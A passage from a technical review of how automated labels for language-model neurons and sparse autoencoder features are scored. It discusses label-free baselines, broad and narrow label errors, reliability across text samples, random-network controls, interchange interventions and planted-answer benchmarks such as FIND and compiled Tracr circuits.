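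The leak may do less harm to comparisons between features. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on both sets (rank correlation 0.73), and a test Chen specified in advance did not show that the leak changes their order. But these results come from one simulator and a small sample, so they don't show that the published rankings are unaffected.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A wrong label can get a high score, even from a judge that reads it carefully, if the scoring formula is insensitive to the error. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 texts. The correct label fits exactly those 10. A broad label fits them and 10 others, and a narrow label fits only 5.

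| Label | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Too broad | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9995 | 0.67 |
| Too narrow | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Recall is the share of active texts that fit the label, precision is the share of fitting texts that are active, and F1 combines the two. Half of the texts that fit the broad label don't activate the feature, but the label's balanced accuracy is almost perfect because very few of the 9,990 inactive texts fit it.

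Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this into two tests of the scores. They started with the best or correct description of a unit in a vision or language model. In the missing labels test, they randomly removed half of the inputs from the set that fit the description. In the extra labels test, they added random inputs to that set until it doubled in size. A sound score should fall in both cases. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of units, in experiments on real units and in calculations for idealized ones.

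| Score | Notices a narrow label | Notices a broad label |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Yes | No |
| Balanced accuracy, AUC | Yes | No |
| Correlation on top-and-random texts | Mostly | No |
| Precision | No | Yes |
| Difference in average activation | No | Yes |
| Inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC | No | Yes |
| Accuracy, Spearman rank correlation | No | No |
| Correlation on uniformly sampled inputs | Yes | Yes |
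| F1, overlap (IoU), cosine similarity, AUPRC | Yes | Yes |

AUC is the chance that a random active text gets a higher rating than a random inactive one. The inverse scores swap the roles of label and activity. IoU divides the number of texts that both fit the label and activate the unit by the number that do either. AUPRC summarizes precision across all levels of recall. Two other scores gave inconclusive results.

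The failures come mostly from units that are rarely active. When a unit was active on more than a tenth of inputs, every score except recall detected the broad label. Sparse autoencoder features are usually active on a far smaller share of inputs.

Correlation passes on uniformly sampled inputs but fails on the "top-and-random" mixture that Bills and colleagues used, because the random half is too small to catch broad labels. If a broad label wrongly fits 1 text in 500, a sample of 25 random texts has only about a 5 percent chance of including such a text.

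Oikarinen and colleagues then tested the scores on units whose function they knew, such as the output units of an image classifier, which each stand for one class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Ordinary correlation did best, at 0.88, while correlation on top-and-random samples reached only 0.66. A score that fails either of the two checks can be rejected, but passing both doesn't prove that it is reliable.

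Many studies showed people only the images that activate a unit most and asked whether the label fit, which measures only recall. Correlation over a full set of images is a sounder score, but Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that it would cost about $600 per label with human judges. They cut that cost about 150-fold by choosing the most informative images and combining noisy ratings better.

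### The same feature, different texts

A label can also depend on which texts the researcher chose. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before automatic labeling existed in its current form. They looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Among questions from Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date, and in novels, they described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these collections would have written a confident label that didn't fit the other two.

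The BERT neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of sentences. Random directions in BERT's activation space looked just as meaningful as the neurons. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82 percent of those for random directions, and 14 percent of sets of random sentences. The researchers' explanation is that similar sentences lie close together in the space, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the resemblance differs between collections.

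Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices affect today's scores. They scored features of two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They changed one thing at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of example texts, the explainer, or the wording of the label. For each change they computed a reliability coefficient:

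reliability = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

The coefficient is near 1 if each feature's score stays about the same when the setup changes, and near 0 if the differences between features are mostly noise. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. By the paper's convention, values under 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or higher are good. Each cell gives the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

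| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label had little effect on its score except in fuzzing, while changing the texts had a large effect in every scoring method. Low agreement between collections of texts could be legitimate, since a feature for legal language may rarely respond to computer code. But scores also disagreed between two general collections of web text, where specialization is a poor explanation, and specialization can't explain low agreement between random draws of texts.

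In each draw, the researchers sampled 10 texts from the 100 that activated a feature most, and the explainer wrote a new label. For one Pythia feature, all five labels described algebraic equations in nearly the same words. Their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking that an explainer keeps producing the same label is therefore not enough to show that the label's score is stable.

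Which features scored highest also depended on the draw. The ten features with the best simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than two random lists would. Anyone who picks a few high-scoring features to study or steer with could therefore be picking them by chance. Researchers often use these scores to compare sparse autoencoder designs, but the design accounted for at most 15 percent of the variation in any score.

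Some of the instability may come from this particular setup. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, and the averages on Apertus rose and fell in almost exactly the same pattern. Random differences between texts should mostly cancel out over more than 150 features, so something else probably differed between the draws, perhaps the order of the test texts. Under the prompt printed in the paper, the simulator gives one number per text, which leaves far fewer numbers to correlate than a prediction for every token would. The fuzzing scores were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so that test had little signal to measure. The reliability coefficients for random draws may therefore understate how reliable the scores would be in other setups. The reshuffled top ten is harder to attribute to the setup, because a shift that affects all features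 equally would leave their order unchanged.

Van der Ben and colleagues say they measured reliability (whether scores are consistent), not validity (whether scores are right). Chen's center rule illustrates the difference because it would give nearly the same result on every run without using the label.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

A label can also be accurate without being evidence of anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights of about the same magnitude as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained model's token vectors. Llama 3.1 70B then labeled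 100 features from each autoencoder and judged the labels by fuzzing.

In the largest model, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained one. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores differ between trained and random single-layer networks. The test can produce low scores, since labels scored close to chance when the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector.

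Labels for a random network can score well, probably because the network still treats the same word in much the same way every time. One feature in an untrained copy was active at the word "papers", and its label correctly described uses of "papers". An auditor who read that label would learn something true about the feature but nothing about what the model does. Other labels for random networks were wrong. One feature's strongest examples all contained "Stark", as in "Tony Stark" and the town of Starkville, but its label described people or entities with authority.

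Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained networks from random ones. For each feature, they took the share *p* of its total activity that fell on each distinct token, and computed the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and entropy rises as activity spreads over more tokens. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random networks. Some features in the trained models had both high entropy and high-scoring labels, a combination that almost never occurred in the random networks.

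The researchers' result concerns average scores, which could be high entirely because of features that detect single words. They tested only one family of models and don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

### Controls for a label score

Given these results, the test needs at least four controls. The first is a shuffled label, which means rerunning the test with another feature's label. If the score barely drops, the judge was getting its answers from something other than the label.

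Shuffling the labels isn't a sufficient control by itself. On Neuronpedia's excerpts, it lowered Jev's score by 94 percent, so Jev's predictions clearly depended on the labels. But a rule that always predicted the center token still scored much higher than Jev, about 0.72 against 0.48. Chen therefore asks researchers to publish the best label-free rule next to every score, and to count a score as evidence only if it beats that rule. Label-free rules need no calls to a language model, so they cost almost nothing to run. Researchers should choose them before seeing the results, because the best of many rules tried afterwards will look better than it is.

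The third control is to repeat the test with several random draws of texts, which multiplies the work by the number of draws. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating scores with caution if their reliability is below 0.5, or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. The fourth control, a random network, requires training another sparse autoencoder, but one can serve as the baseline for all the labels from a layer. Only the part of the average score above that baseline is evidence of learned features.

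A label that is too broad could pass all four. Catching this error requires a score that is sensitive to it, such as F1, and a test set with enough texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature. Random samples rarely contain many such texts, so evaluators have to look for them.

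## Do labels survive inputs and interventions chosen to refute them?

An evaluator can ask a language model to write texts that could refute a label, rather than search for existing ones. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues did this for the GPT-2 XL labels that OpenAI released in 2023. They sampled 300 neurons from those whose labels looked most trustworthy, with simulation scores of at least 0.8.

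### Texts written to fit the label

For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence around each one. If the label is right, the neuron should be active on all 20. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found over 95 percent of them valid. They also searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fit the label.

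Average precision was 0.64, meaning a neuron stayed inactive on about a third of the words that fit its label. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the words that activated a neuron didn't fit its label. The labels contained some information, because their F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for random pairings of labels and neurons.

Within this group, the correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1. All 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. Even so, the result gives no reason to trust a label that scored 0.95 more than one that scored 0.8.

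Some of the errors show what the explainer missed. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and was inactive on weekdays that did not follow "on". Another had a label about small or minor changes but was just as active on "drastic" and "major". Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels that did not cover some of a neuron's activity, and in at least six cases the neuron was active on the opposite of the labeled concept. More often, it was active on something coherent but unrelated to the label.

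The test counts any activation above zero as active. This may understate recall, since Goodfire's later work on another model suggests that most weak activations matter little. It also makes the precision figure more worrying, because even very weak activation would have counted in the label's favor.

### How a wrong label gets a perfect score

Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with a hypothetical neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's top-and-random score used five excerpts of each kind. The top five all contain "2000", as the label predicts. Only a random excerpt that contains "2001" could expose the error. If a share *p* of the corpus contains "2001", the chance of drawing at least one such excerpt is

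1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the wrong label would get a perfect score in about 199 of 200 tests of random excerpts. Catching the error with 95 percent probability would take about 3,000 random excerpts. In a test built from the label, half of the sentences contain "2001", so precision falls to 0.5 and the error is apparent immediately.

Testing a label this way requires knowing what it means, which isn't always clear. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". The label "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. The researchers left ambiguous sentences out of their test sets, but they concluded that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for writing explanations. *Semantic Regexes* later wrote labels in a structured language.

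### Swapping one neuron's value

To test whether the model uses what a neuron encodes, Huang and colleagues ran interchange interventions, which replace a neuron's activation with the value it takes on a different prompt. For a neuron with the label "years", the procedure is:

1. The model reads the base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", and continues with "2024".
2. The model reads the source prompt, "The year after 2000 is". The experimenter records the neuron's activation at the token "2000".
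3. The model reads the base prompt again. At the token "2023", the experimenter overwrites the neuron's activation with the recorded value and changes nothing else. All later layers then compute their results from the altered activation.
4. The experimenter checks the next token. If it is "2001", the intervention succeeded. If it is "2024" or anything else, the intervention failed.

In the second half of the network, the researchers made the swap at the last token of the prompt, because information about the year should have moved there by then. Other tasks included converting miles to kilometers, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they used 256 random pairs of prompts, drawn only from those GPT-2 XL answered correctly without intervention. The share of successful swaps is the interchange intervention accuracy.

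They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behavior as the label implied, so they swapped groups of neurons instead. One group had the highest-scoring labels for the relevant concept, such as numbers or locations, one was chosen at random, and one contained neurons that were active on the relevant words and inactive on the other words in the test prompts.

The paper plots the accuracies as curves rather than tabulating them, but the ranking is consistent. Neurons chosen by their activity did far better than the other groups. Neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as random ones on most tasks, so the labels would have been almost no help to someone editing facts about capitals in GPT-2 XL. The exception was numbers, where the labels beat random selection but remained far behind selection by activity.

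The neurons don't fully explain this failure. Swapping all of them changed the answers on every task, and in the first layer the 20 percent most active on the relevant words accounted for 80 percent of the effect. So useful neurons existed, but the labels didn't identify them. The comparison somewhat favors selection by activity, because that method used the test prompts themselves.

### Telling the failures apart

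A low score doesn't tell a researcher what to fix. *FADE*, whose four measures are clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness, separates several kinds of failure. The formula for clarity is:

clarity = |2*P* − 1|

*P* is the chance that a text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than a random text does. If *P* is 0.8, clarity is 0.6.

One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". Texts about belts seldom activated it, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural texts that activated the feature contained the word. A more precise label would fix this problem. Another feature's label correctly named its main concept, but low purity showed that the feature also responded to other concepts. The label would have to list them all.

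The formula for faithfulness is:

faithfulness = (*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀) / (1 − *R*₀)

*R*₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the highest share at any other setting. If the share rises from 10 to 25 percent, faithfulness is 0.15 / 0.9, or about 0.17.

The researchers applied all four measures to about 1,000 random neurons or features in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b. They wrote their own labels and also tested the ones on Neuronpedia.

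| What the labels describe | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, new labels | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 16,000-feature autoencoder, new labels | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 65,000-feature autoencoder, new labels | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 16,000-feature autoencoder, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 65,000-feature autoencoder, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

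Labels for the larger autoencoder did worse on every measure. The researchers suspect that its features divide concepts more finely, which makes them harder for the explainer to describe precisely. Faithfulness was low throughout and close to zero for neurons, although the measure misses neurons that suppress a concept.

The researchers also applied *FADE* to Transluce's neuron labels. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity.

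### Labels for what a feature does to the output

Low faithfulness is less surprising when the explainer has seen only the texts that activate a feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it made the model produce words about war. The feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but a label based only on the activating texts or only on the amplified outputs would miss this connection.

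They tried two ways of writing labels from the output side. VocabProj passes the feature's direction *v* through the last steps of the model, which normally turn an activation into a score for each possible next token:

*w* = *W* · LayerNorm(*v*)

*W* is the model's output matrix and LayerNorm is its final rescaling step. An explainer then writes a label based on the tokens with the highest and lowest scores in *w*. TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random prompts, then gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

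Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every label from both sides. For the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, the target model continued prompts such as "I think" with the feature amplified, and then with each of two random features amplified instead. A judge had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. These are the pass rates for autoencoder features in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B:

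| Basis of the label | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| VocabProj | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| TokenChange | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| One label from all three kinds of data | 66.6% | 64.9% |
| Three labels joined together | 57.7% | 66.9% |

Labels based on activating texts passed 49.2 percent of the time, but some of those passes may have been lucky guesses. If the judge guessed whenever a label was no help, only about 24 percent of these labels identified the right output. The same calculation gives about 50 percent for the three joined labels.

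Output-based labels don't always do better on the output test. On residual-stream features of Llama-3.1 8B, labels based on activating texts passed 71.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.2 percent for VocabProj. On features from Gemma's MLP layers (the blocks that contain its neurons), labels based on activating texts passed 35.1 percent of the time, barely above chance, and joining all three labels raised this to 49.9 percent.

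The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 percent of the features and described different aspects that fit together for 23 percent. The output label was more general for another 23 percent, and the labels had no clear relation for the remaining 13 percent.

Labels based on outputs can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Some features are "dead", meaning no text in a large collection activates them. Prompts based on the output labels and their token lists activated 62 percent of the dead features sampled from the residual stream and 9.1 percent of those from MLP layers. But 73 percent of the revived features responded to a single token after the start-of-text marker, while sentences written from the labels revived only 12 percent. The result is therefore better evidence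 about the token lists than about the written labels.

### Are neurons the wrong unit?

Huang and colleagues suspected that single neurons were the wrong thing to label, because a network may spread a concept over many of them. They tested this by training a linear probe on groups of neurons with similar labels. F1 rose from 0.60 for one neuron to 0.73 for 16, but a probe on 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so most of the gain came from using more neurons rather than from matching their labels. Goodfire's researchers have since defended neurons as units to label, using descriptions based on experiments, but by then most of the field had turned to sparse autoencoders.

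Labels for autoencoder features often fail in the same way as the label about 2000 and 2001. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labeled as web development instructions. Texts written from that label produced no activation, because the feature responds to the programming language Dart. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

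*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checked labels using regular expressions, which are exact text patterns, as the correct answers. About half of the features received near-perfect labels, with an F1 of at least 0.995, and the rest received labels that were too broad to varying degrees. If a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" never appears anywhere else in the data, the explainer cannot detect the condition. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) looks for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. *SAGE* (2025) uses an agent to test and revise several candidate labels.

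Better labels cannot fix an unreliable feature. To separate unreliable features from bad labels, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a model 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and measured how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters, who didn't know which new texts had activated the feature, called 79 percent of the texts that hadn't activated it indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of the texts that had.

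Those 82 features are only about 6 percent of the group, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded almost 80 percent of the features they sampled, because the features were too rare or were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. Larger autoencoders had less reliable features on average. In early trials, the researchers also gave the writing model automatic labels, and its texts became less likely to activate the feature, which they attribute to the labels being too general.

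Abstract labels are especially easy to get wrong. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) says a test should vary whatever the label treats as irrelevant. For example, a feature for reasoning should survive a change of wording, though a feature for a particular word need not. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* started with reasoning texts that strongly activated such reasoning features and found altered versions that suppressed them. It also found that steering with the features changed benchmark results very little. An earlier version of the paper, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026), suggests this is because reasoning takes many forms but often comes with the same few phrases, such as "therefore". An autoencoder that must describe each activation with few features may keep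 the phrase and drop the rest.

Training the autoencoder may also contribute less than researchers assumed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some components stayed random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. For using features to edit the model's behavior, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

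Interventions on specific tasks also give mixed results. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". Some autoencoder features were strongly active for one name. Removing such a feature lowered the model's preference for the right name, measured in raw token scores, by 0.7 from an average of 3.73. But removing 15 of them together still left the model correct on 98 percent of prompts. The most selective features also tended to have the weakest effects (correlation −0.56), although this result comes from one small model and one task.

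*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used interchange interventions to compare ways of dividing activations into parts on four tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. A method passes if swapping its chosen parts between two prompts changes the answer as predicted. Autoencoder features did no better than the individual numbers in the activation vector. This seems to conflict with *FADE*, where autoencoder features had far more effect than neurons, but the interventions differ. *FADE* scales a feature up and down to find the strongest effect, while an interchange intervention uses only values the model produces on real prompts. A feature can therefore be good for steering even if the model doesn't normally use it to carry the concept in its label.

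The best method in *MIB* was distributed alignment search, which uses interventions to learn which directions in activation space carry a given variable. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a later competition on the same benchmark, methods that could also learn nonlinear transformations did substantially better. So there are better units than neurons for this purpose, but the researcher must specify the variable in advance, whereas an explainer that labels features is supposed to discover it.

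## How accurate are explainers when the right answer was planted?

When a label for a natural neuron fails a test, the explainer may have made a mistake, or the neuron may have no short description. Planting the answer rules out the second possibility. An experimenter writes the function that a unit computes, hides it from the explainer, and compares the explainer's description with that function. Researchers also plant fictional facts or hidden goals in whole models, but the experiments below plant the function of a single unit or component.

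Bills and colleagues tested explainers in 2023 with 19 "neuron puzzles". Each puzzle has a true explanation, sentences with activations that fit it, and several false explanations. The false explanations also help check scoring methods, because a sound score should rank the true explanation above them. One person attempted the puzzles as a human baseline. Nineteen puzzles are too few to show what kinds of function an explainer tends to get wrong.

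### The FIND functions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger collection, with 2,275 functions. Some are ordinary operations on numbers or text. Others imitate neurons that respond to a concept, or parts of a network that recall facts.

| Kind of function | Number | Example | Possible complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | *x* becomes *ax* + *b* | Noise, wrong values on part of the range, two functions combined, a small neural network that only approximates the function |
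| Text | 1,000 | "apple" becomes "elppa" | Two operations in a row |
| Concept | 200 | High for words about plants | Responds to either of two concepts |
| Factual relation | 75 | A country becomes its capital | Returns "undefined" for some inputs, such as countries in Asia |

For the last two kinds, the researchers used the language model Vicuna-13B as a stand-in for a network component. In a concept function, Vicuna must answer 1 if a word is related to the concept and 0 if it isn't. The function's value is

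*s* = *p*₁ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁)

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. Words that people had linked to a concept scored 0.85 on average, and words linked to other concepts scored 0.08. The match is looser for some concepts. The words for "hiking" averaged only 0.38, so a description could be accurate about that function and still disagree with the answer key.

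### From probes to a grade

In the basic test, the explainer is an agent that starts with no examples. It chooses inputs and reads the outputs until it is ready to write a description. GPT-4 took four rounds to describe a function whose planted concept was "road transport".

| Round | Words with a noticeable response | Words with almost none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | car (0.98) | cat, dog, fish, tree, house |
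| 2 | bicycle (0.41) | love, hate, happiness, sadness, airplane |
| 3 | bus (0.98), train (0.13) | boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television |
| 4 | motorcycle (0.95), scooter (0.54) | helicopter, submarine, spaceship |

GPT-4's hypothesis was transport after the second round and ground transport after the third. Its final explanation was that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles. This is slightly too broad, because a train is a ground vehicle and "train" scored only 0.13. That score was evidence for "road" rather than "ground", but GPT-4 didn't use it.

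To grade such a description, a judge model reads it along with three words, one that fits the planted concept and two from other functions, and picks the word that matches. It does this for ten sets of words, and guessing would be right a third of the time. With the description "ground transportation vehicles", the judge would easily pick "bus" over "violin" and "glacier". It could go wrong if one of the other words were "train". *FIND* includes a rail transport function, but if the 20 wrong words come at random from the 139 other single-concept functions, there is only about a 13 percent chance that any come from the rail function. GPT-4's description would therefore probably get full marks.

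Schwettmann and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare descriptions directly with the planted concept. This method was even less sensitive, since GPT-4 treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same answer.

For numeric functions, the explainer also writes code, which the researchers grade by its normalized error:

error = average of (*f* − *g*)² / average of *f*²

Here *f* is the planted function, *g* is the explainer's code, and the averages run over inputs from −128 to 128. An error below 0.1 counts as a success. One planted function stays near 9.7 for low inputs, drops steeply around an input of 5.7, and then stays near 0.7. GPT-4 found both levels but placed the drop between −6 and 0, although its probes had returned 8.05 at 5 and 3.81 at 6. Its code is badly wrong for only about a dozen of the 257 whole-number inputs, so its error is about 0.04 and it would count as a success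 despite misplacing the drop.

### What GPT-4 found and missed

The researchers compared the agent with a version that could only read ten fixed examples, two of them related to the planted function, and with one that received the examples and could then experiment. These are GPT-4's success rates:

| Function and form of the answer | Fixed examples | Own experiments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric, code | not tested | 0.33 | not tested |
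| Text, code | not tested | 0.23 | not tested |
| Text, description | not tested | 0.82 | not tested |
| Concept, description | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Relation, description | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately, though this figure depends heavily on how strict the grading is. For the same text functions, GPT-4 scored 0.82 when a judge matched its descriptions to examples, but 0.23 when its code had to reproduce the outputs exactly. A description can help a judge recognize a function without being precise enough to compute its outputs.

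The score for concepts is low mainly because GPT-4 searched poorly. It tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function for arachnids or *The New York Times*. It did far better when given two relevant words to start from, and further experiments then did not improve the score. For relations, though, experiments raised the score from 0.74 to 0.92.

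The agents usually described the overall pattern correctly but almost always missed local exceptions. If a function returned capitals for every country outside South America and "undefined" for the rest, they would typically say that it maps countries to capitals. Yet relations with exceptions scored slightly higher than those without. Only two of the ten test items came from the part of the domain with the exception, and a judge could still get those right by elimination if the wrong options had nothing to do with countries.

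Weaker models made a more basic error. Llama-2 often invented outputs without running the function. Given a function that responded to journalism, it made up scores of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "car", and concluded from them that the function responded to physical objects.

### Planted neurons in image models

MAIA, the agent that runs experiments on image models, faced a similar test in 2024. Its developers built 85 artificial neurons from an object detector. Each neuron returned the detector's confidence that a chosen concept was in a picture. Some responded to one concept, such as stripes, and some to either of two, such as trains or instruments. Others responded to one concept only when a second was also present, such as a dog with a leash.

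Human judges saw the planted answer with two descriptions and chose the closer one. They preferred MAIA's description 73 percent of the time over one from MILAN, an older method that describes a fixed set of strongly activating images. They preferred MAIA's description 53 percent of the time over one from human experts, who could run the same experiments but labeled only a quarter of the neurons. These figures compare the explainers but don't show how often each was right, since the closer of two descriptions can still be wrong. A better image generator improved MAIA's results, so some of its errors came from its tools.

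An image classifier also has units with known answers that nobody needs to plant, because training assigns each output unit to a class. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, used these units to check a test for labels. The test has an image generator draw pictures of whatever the label describes, and compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary control images. One score is an inverse AUC, the chance that a random generated image activates the neuron more than a random control image does. The other is

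MAD = (average on generated images − average on control images) / standard deviation on control images

For 50 output units in each of four classifiers, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. The MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for correct labels and close to zero for random ones. Generated images activated the units slightly more than natural images of the same class did.

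This shows that the test can tell a correct label from an unrelated one, which is an easy distinction. It would probably miss a label that is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs but its label is "golden retriever", the generated pictures will all activate it and the label will score well. Oikarinen and colleagues found that inverse AUC has this weakness.

Kopf and colleagues then used the test on neurons in hidden layers, where the correct labels were unknown. Near the end of the classifier ResNet50, labels from the methods INVERT and CLIP-Dissect had AUCs of 0.96 and 0.95, while MILAN's had an AUC of 0.44, no better than random labels. INVERT chooses its labels by maximizing AUC, which may give it an advantage. MILAN often produced labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard for an image generator to draw. All methods did worse in earlier layers, where neurons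 usually respond to simpler visual patterns that may be hard to describe.

Researchers still use this test. *LINE* (2026) introduces a newer explainer for image models and describes the test as a way around the shortage of natural images that isolate a single concept. The explainer also generates images of candidate concepts while searching for a label, so it may have some advantage when the score depends on generated images.

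### Networks compiled from known programs

For language models, researchers can grade explainers against published analyses of natural networks, but the explainer may have read them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that, without running any experiments, Claude could list the components that GPT-2 small uses to choose between names in sentences like the one about Mary and John, along with their exact positions and functions. It also guessed something close to the published explanation of a second circuit (a set of components that together perform a task). Planting new circuits avoids this problem because there is no published answer to remember.

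Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested explainers on 84 small transformers built from known programs. A compiler called Tracr turns each program into network weights. Compiled weights look unlike those of a trained network, so the developers of an earlier benchmark, InterpBench, had trained new networks to perform the same steps in the same components, with a penalty when other components contributed. Khan and colleagues used the programs to write a correct description of each of the 163 components. The components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers.

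One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "c, x, a", it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP layer in the network detects "x", and an attention head in the next layer computes the fraction. An explainer can test its guess about the MLP's role by replacing the MLP's activation at "x" with one from another letter. If the guess is right, the outputs should all become 0.

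The explainer, an agent called HyVE, receives a list of the components that form the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. For each component it records activations, proposes a role, and writes code for an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent can try again, up to three proposals in total. At the end it assigns the component one of five general roles, describes what the component does, and states what task the whole circuit performs. Two judge models grade the written answers, and the lower grade counts. In the table, a partly correct description earns half a point.

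| Model running the agent | General role | Description of component | Task of circuit | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

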